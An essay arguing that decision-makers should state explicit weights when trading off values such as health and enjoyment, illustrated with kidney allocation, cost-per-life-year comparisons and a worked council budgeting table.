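A hospital with one kidney and two patients has to do something with the kidney, even if the patients' claims are incommensurable. Governments likewise have to decide how much to spend on road safety, vaccines and schools, whether or not anyone has worked out how these compare.

Comparisons made without an explicit scale still affect people, but they are harder to see. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the costs of more than 500 life-saving measures in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. Few people would defend that range if they had to write it down. Moving money from the most expensive measures to the cheapest would save many more lives, whatever a life is worth.

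Explicit numbers are also easier to correct. Critics could object to the very low disability weight for deafness because it was in a published table, and a later revision raised it. An official who gave little priority to deaf people might never have had to explain why. Likewise, if a language model will recommend who gets a kidney, it is safer to know the weights behind its recommendations than to discover them from the results.

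People may treat a published weight as a measurement when it began as a rough compromise, and a single score hides the disagreements that went into it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe people as first evaluating their options separately for each value, then weighing the values against each other as far as they can, and finally deciding, sometimes with part of the ranking still missing. As a possible remedy, a group can follow the same steps on paper.

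Suppose a council has money for only one project and scores each proposal out of 10 for health and enjoyment. Some members would give health half the weight, and others would give it 70%.

| Project | Health | Enjoyment | Score with health at 50% | Score with health at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinic** | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| **Park** | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| **Swimming pool** | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

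The pool wins with either weight, so the council can build it without settling how much health matters. If the pool proves too expensive, the choice depends on the weights, because the clinic beats the park only when health counts for more than 60%. The members can then debate whether health deserves that much weight, or vote on it, and residents who disagree will know what to challenge.
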